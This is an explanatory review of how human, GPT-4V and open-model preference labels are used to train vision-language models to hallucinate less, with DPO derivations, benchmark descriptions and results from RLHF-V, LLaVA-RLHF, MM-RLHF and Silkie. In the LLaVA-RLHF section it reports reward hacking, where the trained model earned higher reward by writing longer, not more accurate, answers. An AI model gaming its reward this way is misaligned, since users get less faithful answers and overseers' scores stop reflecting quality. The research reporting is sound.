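# Accuracy, cost and training value of open-model, GPT-4V and human labels for visual hallucination

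## Visual hallucination and how preference labels are used to reduce it

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text, usually a question or an instruction, and answers in text. Researchers also call VLMs multimodal large language models or large vision-language models. A visual hallucination is a statement in the model's answer that the image contradicts or does not support. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) distinguishes three types: objects that are not in the image, wrong attributes of objects that are in the image, and wrong relations between objects. These errors are most harmful when the user cannot check the image, for example when a visually impaired person relies on the model for guidance.

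One way to reduce visual hallucination is to train the model on pairs of answers, with a label for each pair showing which answer contains less hallucination. The labels can come from people, from OpenAI's proprietary model GPT-4V, or from open models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

### One image, two descriptions

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked several models what a photograph was about. It shows a small black dog on a living room floor, watching a television with another dog on the screen. One two-sentence answer reports the dog, the floor, the television and the dog on the screen. Another, from the open model InstructBLIP, starts with much the same facts but then adds three dogs that are not in the photo: one near the left side of the television, one closer to the centre and one towards the right.

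A preference pair consists of an image, a question and two answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. The person or model that chooses the better answer is the labeler. Here the labeler should mark the short description as preferred and the one with the extra dogs as rejected.

This pair is easy to label. If the short answer had called the dog brown, the labeler would have to weigh one wrong colour against three invented animals, and two careful labelers might well disagree. Yu and colleagues report that annotators often face this dilemma with long answers, each of which has its own merits and flaws.

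Developers use pairs, rather than just showing the model more good descriptions, partly because imitation gives the model no examples of what to avoid. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) add a second reason in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. The people or programs that write example answers for imitation do not know what the VLM can make out in an image. If an answer mentions a detail too small for the model to perceive, the model learns to guess at such details. A rejected answer gives it evidence that a guess was wrong.

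### The DPO loss

A common way to train on preference pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a replacement for a longer procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In that procedure developers first fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$, where $x$ is the image with its question and $y$ is the answer. They then train the VLM to earn high scores without drifting far from its starting point. The best possible model under those two demands has a known form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. Up to a rescaling factor, it is

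$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that a model gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the VLM from before training. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the procedure keeps the model close to that copy. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by $Z(x)$, which is the same for every answer to a given question, makes the probabilities sum to one.

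Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,[\log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)]$. So the reward is already implicit in the two models, and nobody has to train a separate network for it. The last ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model of choice, under which the preferred answer $y_w$ beats the rejected answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Both answers belong to the same image and question, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

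$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(x,y_w) - \rho(x,y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The term $\rho(x,y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The expression inside $\sigma$, called the margin here, measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. Before the first training step, the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

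With a correct label on the dog pair, a training step makes the two-sentence description more probable relative to the one with the extra dogs. Both probabilities may fall, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. The step also acts on whole answers, since a model's log-probability for an answer is the sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words). InstructBLIP's accurate opening therefore becomes relatively less probable along with its invented dogs. Only training on many pairs can separate the two, because accurate statements appear in both preferred and rejected answers, while invented ones appear mostly in rejected answers.

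With a wrong label, the same step moves the model towards the description with three dogs that are not there, because the loss does not check the label against the image. A wrong label can also get more weight than a correct one, since the weight of a step is proportional to one minus $\sigma$ of the margin. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses $\beta = 0.1$. If earlier training has raised the log-probability of the accurate description by 2 and lowered that of the inaccurate one by 3, this value gives a margin of 0.5, and the correct label has a weight of 0.38. Swapping the labels changes the margin to −0.5 and raises the weight to 0.62. The loss therefore gives a mislabelled pair the same high weight as a hard example that the model has yet to learn. How much a minority of such pairs changes the finished model has to be tested by experiment.

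Sun and colleagues kept the two-stage procedure for LLaVA-RLHF instead of using DPO. Their labels train the reward model and affect the VLM only through that model's scores. A wrong label enters one stage earlier than in DPO, but it still pushes the VLM toward the worse response.

### Who writes the answers and who labels them

Human labels come from annotators who look at the image and either choose the answer with fewer hallucinations or correct the false passages. Developers get GPT-4V labels by sending the model the image, the answers and a scoring guide, as Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) did in *Silkie*, and then turning its scores into preference pairs. Open-model labels come from a VLM that developers run on their own machines. In *RLAIF-V*, that VLM checks an answer one factual claim at a time.

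Developers of a preference dataset choose who labels the answers and, separately, who writes them. The answers can be on-policy, meaning sampled from the model about to be trained, or come from other models or people. A dataset with human labels can still have model-written answers. In *MM-RLHF* (2025), for example, people judge answers from strong existing models.

| Work | Who writes the answers | Who labels them |
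|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (LLaVA-RLHF) | The model about to be trained | Crowdworkers |
| Yu and colleagues (*RLHF-V*) | The open model Muffin writes the rejected answer; annotators correct it to make the preferred one | The same annotators, through their corrections |
| Li and colleagues (*Silkie*) | Four models per question, drawn from a pool of 12 | GPT-4V |
| Yu and colleagues (*RLAIF-V*) | The model about to be trained, sampled several times | An open model, in one set-up the same model |
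| *MM-RLHF* | Other models, among them Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B | People |

Who writes the answers matters because two answers can differ in style as well as accuracy. In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues divide the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts: the behaviour people want, shallow features that happen to go with it in the data, and random variation in wording. DPO learns from all three together. The accurate description of the dog has two sentences and InstructBLIP's has seven, so a model trained on many such pairs could learn to be brief rather than accurate. *RLAIF-V* tries to prevent this by sampling all candidate answers from one model under identical settings, changing only the random seed, so that both answers in a pair share a style.

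The pool of models in *Silkie* includes GPT-4V, which therefore scores some of its own answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the scores in its favour. The labels also reflect more than hallucination. GPT-4V rates each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations, and the answer with the higher average is preferred in each pair, with ties discarded. The preferred answer can therefore be the one less faithful to the image. For example, an answer with scores of 5, 3 and 5 averages 4.3 and beats one with scores of 2, 5 and 5, which averages 4.0.

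Two datasets with different labelers usually have different writers too, and their labelers often judged different things. If training on one dataset produces a better model, the labels may not be the reason.

### How researchers measure hallucination

Object HalBench, one of four benchmarks that recur in this literature, is based on CHAIR, a metric that *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced for captions. In the version from *RLHF-V*, a model describes 300 images from COCO, a public collection with object annotations, in response to eight differently worded prompts. ChatGPT then lists the objects that each description mentions, and a program compares them with the annotations. The response-level hallucination rate is the share of answers with at least one false object, among answers that mention any COCO object. The mention-level rate is the share of false mentions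 among all mentions of COCO objects. If an answer names ten COCO objects and one is absent from the image, the whole answer counts as hallucinated in the response-level rate, but only one of its ten mentions counts as false in the mention-level rate.

The check covers only which kinds of object appear. It ignores colours, positions, actions, numbers and any objects outside COCO's 80 categories. InstructBLIP's three extra dogs would pass, because the annotation for the photograph would list a dog. A model can also lower both rates by saying less, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions.

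Sun and colleagues' MMHal-Bench covers more kinds of error with far fewer items. Its 96 questions, each about a different image, fall into eight categories, such as counting, spatial relations and objects that are not there. One question is whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry, when the bread has no jam. Sun and colleagues chose questions on which an early version of the open model LLaVA hallucinated. A text-only GPT-4 receives the names of objects in the image, a reference answer written by a person and the model's answer, then rates the model's answer from 0 to 6. A rating of 3 or more means no hallucination.

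GPT-4 grades answers without the image, so it has to guess whether a detail missing from the reference is true. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases on whether answers from two models contained a hallucination. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues tested the harder task of choosing the better of two answers or calling a tie, and human annotators accepted 85 of 100 verdicts. Yu and colleagues attribute the errors to incomplete image information. The scale also rewards caution, since an uninformative answer without a hallucination earns 3 and a very informative one with a single hallucination earns 2. *RLHF-V* used people to judge the hallucination rate on these questions because its authors did not trust GPT-4 to do it, whereas *RLAIF-V* used GPT-4, so rates from the two papers are not interchangeable even though they carry the same name.

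*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does not use a language-model grader. Its annotators recorded the objects in 1,004 images, the attributes of those objects and which objects touch, along with absent objects that a model might plausibly imagine. The benchmark has 14,216 yes/no questions based on these annotations. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The F1 score, which concerns the questions whose right answer is "no", is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's "no" answers that are right) and recall (the share of those questions that the model answers with "no"). A model that always answered "no" would have perfect recall, so Wang and colleagues compute accuracy over all the questions.

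AMBER's yes/no questions could expose InstructBLIP's error only if one of them asked about the number of dogs. The yes/no format measures how a model responds to a suggestion, not what it says unprompted in a long description. The questions about relations cover only direct contact between two objects. AMBER has a second part in which models describe images freely, but *RLAIF-V* reports results only for the yes/no part.

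For MHumanEval, also from *RLHF-V*, people check models' answers to 146 items, 50 from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench, and can catch any kind of false statement. In the original version, they mark each hallucinated passage and its type. To save money, *RLAIF-V* had them give only one verdict on the whole answer. An answer with one wrong colour therefore gets the same verdict as one with five invented people, and omissions don't count. With only 146 items, chance alone gives a rate near 50% a 95% interval of about eight percentage points either way, so a gap of two or three points between models means little.

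### Four quantities to compare

The best source of labels for reducing visual hallucination depends on four quantities that are easy to confuse. The first, label accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer contains less hallucination than the rejected one. The second, agreement, is how often two labelers reach the same verdict. It can be high even when both are wrong, for example if both overlook a dog that the answer mentions but the image doesn't show. Agreement also depends on how ties are treated, and some published figures count them as successes.

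Cost covers payments to annotators, fees for a proprietary model, or computing time for an open one. Training gain is the fall in hallucination after a model has trained on the labels. It depends on the accuracy of the labels, the starting model, the number of pairs, the source of the answers and the benchmark used. A less accurate labeler could still produce a larger gain if it were cheap enough to label many more pairs, as long as its errors were not all biased in the same direction.

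## The case for human labels

Human labellers can check an answer for hallucination against the image itself. In 2023 this gave them a clear advantage over GPT-4, whose public interface accepted only text, so researchers had to describe the image with captions and object coordinates. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, used GPT-4 this way to check detailed descriptions and found that it often missed hallucinations and penalised correct statements. The advantage has since shrunk because GPT-4V and open VLMs accept images.

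Two other arguments for human labels have held up better over time. Annotators can mark the exact words that are wrong and correct them. Human judgement is also the usual standard for testing other labelers. For example, *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for hallucinations induced by a question's premise, uses the model Qwen3.5-Flash as its grader. To justify that choice, it reports that the model's grades matched its authors' own verdicts, made without seeing those grades, on 95.5% of 200 answers. Human judgement is the standard partly by definition, though, since such tests count a disagreement as the model's error even if the person overlooked something in the image.

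### Comparing whole answers: LLaVA-RLHF

Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons from crowdworkers. Each worker saw an image, a conversation and two candidates for the last reply, and chose the one with fewer hallucinations. If the two tied, the worker chose the more helpful one. Helpfulness therefore could not outweigh a hallucination, whereas it can in *Silkie*'s averaged scores.

These labels alone did not reduce hallucination. The original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 1.3 on MMHal-Bench's 0-to-6 scale, and fine-tuning it on additional human-annotated data raised the score to 1.8. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the comparisons left the score at 1.8. The reward model had started as a copy of a fine-tuned VLM and sometimes failed to detect hallucinations, so the VLM being trained could earn higher rewards by writing longer answers instead of more accurate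 ones, a problem known as reward hacking.

Their remedy, Factually Augmented RLHF, gives the reward model text about the image. For a COCO image, it receives five captions, both during training on the comparisons and when scoring new answers. If an answer mentions three dogs and all the captions mention one, the captions are evidence against the answer even if the reward model can't recognize the dogs in the image. Sun and colleagues also added penalties for length and for wrong answers to questions with a known answer. With these changes, the 7B model scored 2.1.

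Of the 0.8-point difference between the original and final models, 0.5 came from the fine-tuning data and 0.3 from the augmented procedure. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 0.3 came from the captions or the penalties. But both runs used the same comparisons, which suggests that the weak point was the reward model's ability to learn from them. A comparison records only which of two whole answers is better, so the reward model has to infer which words made the difference.

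### Marking the wrong words: M-HalDetect

Gunjal and colleagues built M-HalDetect, a dataset of 16,000 human-annotated image descriptions. InstructBLIP wrote four descriptions for each of 4,000 COCO images. Ten annotators, who had first reached 85% accuracy on example tasks, divided each description into segments and marked each segment as accurate, inaccurate or analysis. The analysis label was for interpretation that can't be checked against the image, such as a remark about the vibrancy of urban life.

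Gunjal and colleagues used the marks to train a reward model that classifies each sentence of a description. It put only 71% of sentences in the right one of the three classes, but this was enough to be useful. When InstructBLIP wrote 64 descriptions per image and the reward model picked the best, the share of inaccurate words fell from 29% to 13%, according to people who checked the results on 50 new images. (The count leaves out analysis.)

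Writing 64 descriptions to keep one is slow, so it is worth having a way to train the VLM itself on the marks. Gunjal and colleagues adapted DPO to work on single segments, with no pairs at all:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta k)\right], \qquad k = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the segment is accurate} \\ -r & \text{if it is inaccurate} \end{cases}, \qquad r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

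Here $y$ is one segment and $x$ is everything before it, including the image. Training raises the probability of accurate segments, lowers that of inaccurate ones and ignores those labelled analysis. It reduced the share of inaccurate words from 29% to 17%. Treating analysis segments as inaccurate eliminated the gain. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this happens because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis. A model trained to avoid that sentence keeps writing and may have nothing accurate left to describe.

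Yu and colleagues object in *RLHF-V* that such marks show a model what was wrong but not what would have been right. If an annotator marks "brown" in "a brown dog", the model learns to avoid "brown" but not that the dog is black.

### Correcting the answer: RLHF-V

The *RLHF-V* annotators rewrote only the hallucinated segments of Muffin's answers, producing 1,400 pairs of original and corrected answers. The answers average 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Of the corrections, 41% concern objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

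A correction carries more information than a ranking. Choosing the better of two answers gives at most one bit, while identifying one wrong word among 64 can give six bits, even before the annotator writes the replacement. The annotator also implicitly accepts every word left unchanged.

The DPO loss can use this information. In the dog example, it also penalised InstructBLIP's accurate opening. In a corrected pair, every word before the first correction has the same probability in both answers, so it cancels out of the margin. The unchanged words after it nearly cancel, since only their context differs. The margin therefore mostly reflects the difference between the wrong words and the right ones. The two answers also share a style.

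Yu and colleagues strengthen this effect with dense direct preference optimization (DDPO), which gives corrected words extra weight. It keeps the DPO loss but replaces each answer's log-probability with a weighted average:

$$\log \pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i|x,y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i|x,y_{<i})\right], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$$

The tokens $y_u$ are unchanged, the tokens $y_c$ belong to corrected segments, and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $y_i$. Dividing by $N$ keeps an answer's length from affecting its score. Yu and colleagues set the weight $\gamma$ to 5. In an answer of 64 tokens with 8 corrected, the corrected tokens carry one eighth of the weight in ordinary DPO and 40/96, or 42%, in DDPO.

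The paper's best-known result, a 34.8% relative cut in hallucination, covers only objects. The share of MHumanEval answers with an object hallucination fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share with a hallucination of any type fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative cut of about a quarter.

Some of this improvement came before the preference training, when Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about images with human answers. That step alone lowered the overall rate to 65.1%, half of the total fall. It did not reduce object errors, which were at 34.3% afterwards, so the improvement there does seem to come from the corrections. The dense loss mattered less. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs gave an overall rate of 57.5%, which differs from the dense-loss result by about three answers out of 146.

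On Object HalBench, the response-level hallucination rate fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, slightly below GPT-4V's 13.6%. But GPT-4V mentioned about twice as many objects per answer, which gave it more chances to be wrong. GPT-4V still did better on MHumanEval, with an overall hallucination rate of 45.9%.

To compare corrections with rankings, Yu and colleagues also trained their model, Muffin, on 2,200 of the LLaVA-RLHF comparisons. About 200 corrections gave a similar hallucination rate. Some of this advantage may come from training Muffin on its own mistakes, since it generated the answers that annotators corrected, while a version of LLaVA generated the ranked answers. Consistent with this, the same corrections reduced LLaVA's hallucination rate by only 5.9% in relative terms.

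Corrections also keep the preferred answer close to what the model can already do. When Yu and colleagues instead fine-tuned their model to imitate 1,200 GPT-4V descriptions, the model mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and 75.3% of its MHumanEval answers contained a hallucination. Developers can combine corrections with ratings. According to the survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), the preference data for Llama 3.1 has ratings on a seven-point scale, and annotators could edit the chosen answer.

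### Human labels at scale: MM-RLHF

*MM-RLHF* is much larger. More than 50 annotators, supported by eight experts, worked for two months on about 30,000 questions and produced over 120,000 ranked pairs. They scored each answer for faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, gave reasons for the scores and then ranked the answers. If all the answers were equally poor, annotators wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, they inserted an error into one to create a rejected answer. Experts checked the work periodically, and annotators redid low-quality samples.

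MM-RLHF argues that models miss subtle differences between answers and fail to notice faulty questions. In one example, a geometry problem asks for the length of a side but doesn't give enough information to work it out. GPT-4o ranked an answer with an invented solution highest, whereas the human annotators pointed out that the problem had no solution. In another example, the question asks about a detail that isn't in the image, and several models answered anyway.

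The annotators' written reasons also improved the reward model. When trained only on the rankings, it picked the better answer in 75% of test pairs. Training it to write the annotators' reasons before judging the answers raised this to 79%, and having GPT-4o expand those reasons raised it to 85%.

On the same 170 test pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the human ranking 74% of the time, which supports using human labels. But agreement was 95% on questions with long answers and only 56% on those with short ones. These figures are rough because each category has just ten questions, but they don't support the argument that people are most needed to catch subtle errors in long answers.

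The effect on hallucination was modest too. After training on the full dataset, the 7B model LLaVA-OneVision still hallucinated on 38.5% of MMHal-Bench questions, the same as before, though its average score rose from 3.22 to 4.08. Its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 44.0% to 41.7%. The gains in conversation and safety were far larger. This is roughly what one would expect when the labels cover many qualities at once and the answers come from other models. The number of human labels is therefore a poor predictor of how much they will reduce hallucination.

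### Disagreement, missed details and ageing

If human labels are the standard, it matters how often annotators agree. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurement. Its dataset, SHEEP, contains 20,000 answers to questions about images in four languages. Five VLMs wrote 18,400 of the answers, and people wrote the other 1,600 with deliberate errors. Three annotators independently marked the hallucinated spans in each answer. SHEEP is for testing hallucination detectors and has no preference pairs, but its annotation task is similar to M-HalDetect's.

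Annotators' agreement on whether a randomly chosen model answer contained any hallucination was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chance on this scale is a coin flip, so 0.41 means that two annotators gave the same verdict about 70% of the time. Agreement was 0.57, or about 78%, for the answers with deliberate errors. People who ranked whole answers for VLFeedback, the dataset behind *Silkie*, agreed in 76% of cases.

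Annotators agreed even less on which words were wrong. All three found a hallucination in a SHEEP answer claiming that a black sheep is grazing, but one marked the entire answer and the other two marked different fragments. People can identify the exact wrong words, but another annotator may well choose different ones.

Some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of defining hallucination rather than from carelessness. SHEEP's guidelines count "a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the beach could be anywhere, but allow "a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is visible, and many cases fall in between. The problem also occurs with text, for which *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports similarly moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.46.

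Developers can collect several verdicts per answer. If each SHEEP annotator were right 82% of the time and their errors were independent, two of them would agree about 70% of the time, and a majority of three would be right 91% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, since a detail that one person overlooks is often hard for everyone. A narrower question also helps. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), another text dataset, annotators saw an original answer beside an edited version and judged whether the edit had introduced a hallucination. Agreement was much higher, with kappas from 0.74 to 0.83. A second annotator who checks an RLHF-V correction would have a similar task.

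In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) respond more radically to the cost and inconsistency of preference labels by training a reward model without human preferences. They taught it to score a web caption above an altered copy. After further training on answers that an automatic verifier had labelled, it reduced hallucination in captions by 5.1 points on CHAIR. Measuring that reduction still depended on people, because CHAIR relies on human annotations of the objects in each image.

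Annotators also get tired and miss things in long answers. MM-RLHF's annotators needed about six minutes to assess one long answer carefully. M-HalDetect let its annotators skip words in sentences with many segments and counted unmarked words as accurate, so any error an annotator missed was labelled accurate. Qualification tests and repeat annotation catch some of these mistakes. Another option is to give annotators more information. The guidelines in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) provide captions and object locations along with the image, much as Sun and colleagues did for their reward model.

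Human labels also become outdated, because they describe the mistakes of particular models. To avoid this, Mickus and colleagues propose using errors written by people. They tested ten VLMs as hallucination detectors and found that scores on the human-written answers correlated with scores on answers from each of the five models (0.71 to 0.92). Human-written errors therefore work for a benchmark, but they are less promising for training, since a model gains little from learning to avoid mistakes it would never have made.

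A reward model trained on human labels of one model's output can also help with newer models, at least for a while. Gunjal and colleagues trained one on InstructBLIP's descriptions and used it to choose the best of 16 answers from mPLUG-Owl, another open model, which reduced the share of inaccurate words from 52% to 29%. For LLaVA, which hallucinated less to begin with, the share fell only from 19.5% to 16.6%. Collecting new labels whenever the model changes is more reliable, but Sun and colleagues considered this too costly. Cost is also why later datasets turned to AI feedback, according to *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026).

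## The case for GPT-4V labels

A proprietary model can apply one scoring guide to tens of thousands of answers about medical scans, documents and everyday photographs, for a fraction of a cent per answer. GPT-4V can also take the image as input, which the text-only GPT-4 could not do. In *Silkie* (December 2023), Li and colleagues used both advantages to build VLFeedback, a preference dataset several times larger than the human-labelled ones of the time, and trained a model on it, also called Silkie. In *VLFeedback* (2024), Li, Xie and colleagues enlarged the dataset and repeated several of the tests, and some results differed.

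### From instructions to preference pairs

The 2024 version starts with 82,385 instructions (questions or requests) about 67,000 images. Just over half come from LLaVA and SVIT, two collections whose instructions ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote from text descriptions of the images. Many of the others cover a special skill, such as reading text in images (13,770 instructions) or interpreting biomedical images (about 8,200). Another 2,127 are for red-teaming, which means they try to provoke biased or harmful answers.

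At least four models, drawn at random from GPT-4V and 11 open models, answer each instruction. The open models include Qwen-VL-Chat, the starting point for Silkie, and two versions of LLaVA-RLHF, so some answers already reflect training on human labels.

GPT-4V then receives the image, the instruction, the answers and the guidelines for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics in a single request. It returns 1-to-5 scores with a short reason for each. In this direct scoring, GPT-4V rates each answer as a whole and does not have to list its false claims. The guidelines for visual faithfulness leave much to GPT-4V's judgment. For example, an answer with "minor deviations" from the image should get 2, but one with "subtle inaccuracies" should get 3.

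To turn scores into pairs, Li and colleagues compare the average score of every answer with that of every other. With $K$ answers there are $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, or six for four answers. Here are invented scores for four answers to the question about the dog watching television:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Visual faithfulness | Ethics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: detailed, with one dog too many | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.33 |
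| B: brief and accurate | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.33 |
| C: brief, with the floor the wrong colour | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.00 |
| D: mostly wrong | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.67 |

These scores give five pairs: A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. In the first of them the preferred answer is the less faithful one. A and B tie, so the dataset loses the comparison between an invented dog and a fully accurate description. If $h$, $v$ and $e$ are the scores for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics, answer 1 beats a more faithful answer 2 whenever

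$$(h_1-h_2)+(e_1-e_2) > v_2-v_1$$

Most answers get an ethics score close to 5, so in practice helpfulness and faithfulness decide most pairs, with equal weight.

The full dataset has about 399,400 pairs. Four answers to each instruction could produce 494,310, so about a fifth are missing, presumably because some answers tied. Li and colleagues concede that averaging may not be the best way to combine the scores. A developer who cares only about hallucination could rank the same answers by visual faithfulness alone.

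### How often people agree with GPT-4V

In their December 2023 paper, Li and colleagues asked three annotators to compare the overall quality of the answers in 100 random pairs, using the same guidelines as GPT-4V. On average, the annotators agreed with GPT-4V in 83.1% of cases. The paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell whether 83.1% is good.

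In the 2024 study, six volunteers in two groups judged 200 random pairs from the general dataset and 200 from the red-teaming part. On the general pairs, people agreed with GPT-4V as often as with one another, 76% of the time. On the red-teaming pairs, they agreed with GPT-4V 71% of the time and with one another 69% of the time. With 200 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the small difference on the red-teaming pairs could be due to chance.

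This is good evidence that GPT-4V can replace a single annotator for judging overall quality. Agreement of 76% would mean that GPT-4V and the typical volunteer each pick the better answer about 86% of the time if everyone's errors were independent, which is doubtful. Different people's mistakes partly cancel out over many pairs, but GPT-4V may make the same mistake thousands of times, and a model trained on its labels with DPO will learn that mistake. The volunteers judged overall quality, so their agreement does not show how often the preferred answer contains less hallucination.

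Both papers include two pairs on which every annotator disagreed with GPT-4V. In one, the question is whether an analogue clock with a white frame is on the wall. All the annotators said it is, and one answer correctly gives its position. GPT-4V missed the clock. It rated the correct answer 1 for visual faithfulness and the answer that denied the clock 5 on all three scales. Training on this pair teaches a VLM to deny an object in plain view. Qwen-VL-Chat already had this fault. In another of the papers' examples, it denies in much the same words that a vase with a red flower stands on a stool.

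The other pair describes animals in a barn. The preferred answer is about 210 words long and breaks off mid-sentence. GPT-4V marked it down for calling the picture black and white, but counted its mention of ear tags as useful detail. All the annotators thought the ear tags were hallucinated. The rejected answer is a single sentence about a cow and a calf. GPT-4V detected no calf and gave the sentence 1 for both helpfulness and faithfulness, compared with 4 and 3 for the long answer.

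### What Silkie gained

Li and colleagues made Silkie by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL-Chat with DPO on VLFeedback. They tested hallucination on MMHal-Bench and general ability on several other benchmarks, including MME and MM-Vet. MME consists of yes/no questions and has separate scores for perception, such as recognising landmarks, and cognition, such as arithmetic and translation. MM-Vet has open-ended questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers.

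They also trained the same model without GPT-4V's scores. In "longest as best", the longest answer is always the preferred one. In "GPT-4V as best", it is always the answer that GPT-4V wrote. A further version used no pairs and simply imitated GPT-4V's answers. The 2024 results were as follows:

| Training of Qwen-VL-Chat | MMHal-Bench | MME perception | MME cognition | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
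| None | 2.89 | 1439.1 | 362.5 | 45.7 |
| DPO, longest as best | 2.73 | 1333.5 | 343.6 | 46.8 |
| DPO, GPT-4V as best | 2.76 | 1210.0 | 248.6 | 45.9 |
| Imitation of GPT-4V's answers | 3.30 | 1582.5 | 333.6 | 50.7 |
| DPO on GPT-4V's labels (Silkie) | 3.02 | 1539.6 | 397.1 | 49.9 |

Silkie beat Qwen-VL-Chat on every benchmark, with gains of 6.9% in perception and 9.5% in cognition. Training the model to prefer the longest answer, or always to prefer GPT-4V's own answer, made hallucination worse, so GPT-4V's scores must reflect more than those two preferences. Always preferring GPT-4V's answer did especially badly on MME because the model learned to give detailed answers to yes-or-no questions.

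The improvement in hallucination was small, however. A gain of 0.13 per question is about 12 points in total over 96 questions, each worth up to six. The score for "longest as best" moved by 0.14 between the two papers, from 2.59 to 2.73, so a difference of this size may not mean much. On the other hand, Silkie's answers averaged 27 words against Qwen-VL-Chat's 22, which gave it slightly more room for error. Li and colleagues add that the gains on MME came mainly from reading text, fine-grained recognition and code reasoning, and less from recognising colours and positions, where hallucinations are common.

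Results from training models to imitate GPT-4V complicate the case for its labels. In one test, imitation raised the MMHal-Bench score to 3.30, far more than the labels did, although it lowered cognition. In the *RLHF-V* experiments, imitating GPT-4V's descriptions increased hallucination. The two tests used different starting models, and *RLHF-V* relied on human checkers while MMHal-Bench uses a text-only GPT-4, so it isn't clear which result would hold elsewhere.

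Results with other models and benchmarks are more favourable to the labels. DPO on VLFeedback raised the MMHal-Bench scores of two versions of LLaVA-Next, a newer open model, by 0.33 and 0.30. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites another team's scores on Object HalBench, which put Silkie's response-level hallucination rate at 25.3%, against 36.0% for Qwen-VL-Chat. The difference on AMBER's free descriptions is only two points, 29.0% against 31.0%.

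Wang and colleagues also trained models directly on 10,000 of the GPT-4V-labelled pairs. The response-level hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 54.7% to 49.0% on Object HalBench but rose from 57% to 65% on MMHal-Bench. The rates for Bunny, a smaller model, changed by only one or two points, rising on one benchmark and falling on the other. GPT-4V labels can therefore reduce hallucination, but the benefit depends heavily on the starting model and the benchmark.

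### Human and GPT-4V labels in equal numbers

Li and colleagues compared their labels with the human corrections in *RLHF-V*. That dataset had 1,400 pairs, so they took 1,400 instructions from VLFeedback and paired the highest-rated answer to each with the lowest-rated one. They then trained Qwen-VL-Chat on each set.

The human labels did better than the GPT-4V labels on hallucination but worse on general ability. Training on the human-labeled *RLHF-V* data improved the MMHal-Bench score but lowered the MME cognition and MM-Vet scores. Training on the GPT-4V-labeled VLFeedback pairs improved the MME perception and MM-Vet scores and left the MMHal-Bench and MME cognition scores roughly unchanged.

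Li and colleagues attribute this to the narrow scope of *RLHF-V* and argue that comparing the datasets at equal size understates the value of labels that are so easy to collect. Their scaling test partly supports their argument. Scores on MME and MM-Vet hardly changed until the model had trained on a fifth of VLFeedback, and 1,400 instructions are less than 2% of it. But they did not measure hallucination in that test.

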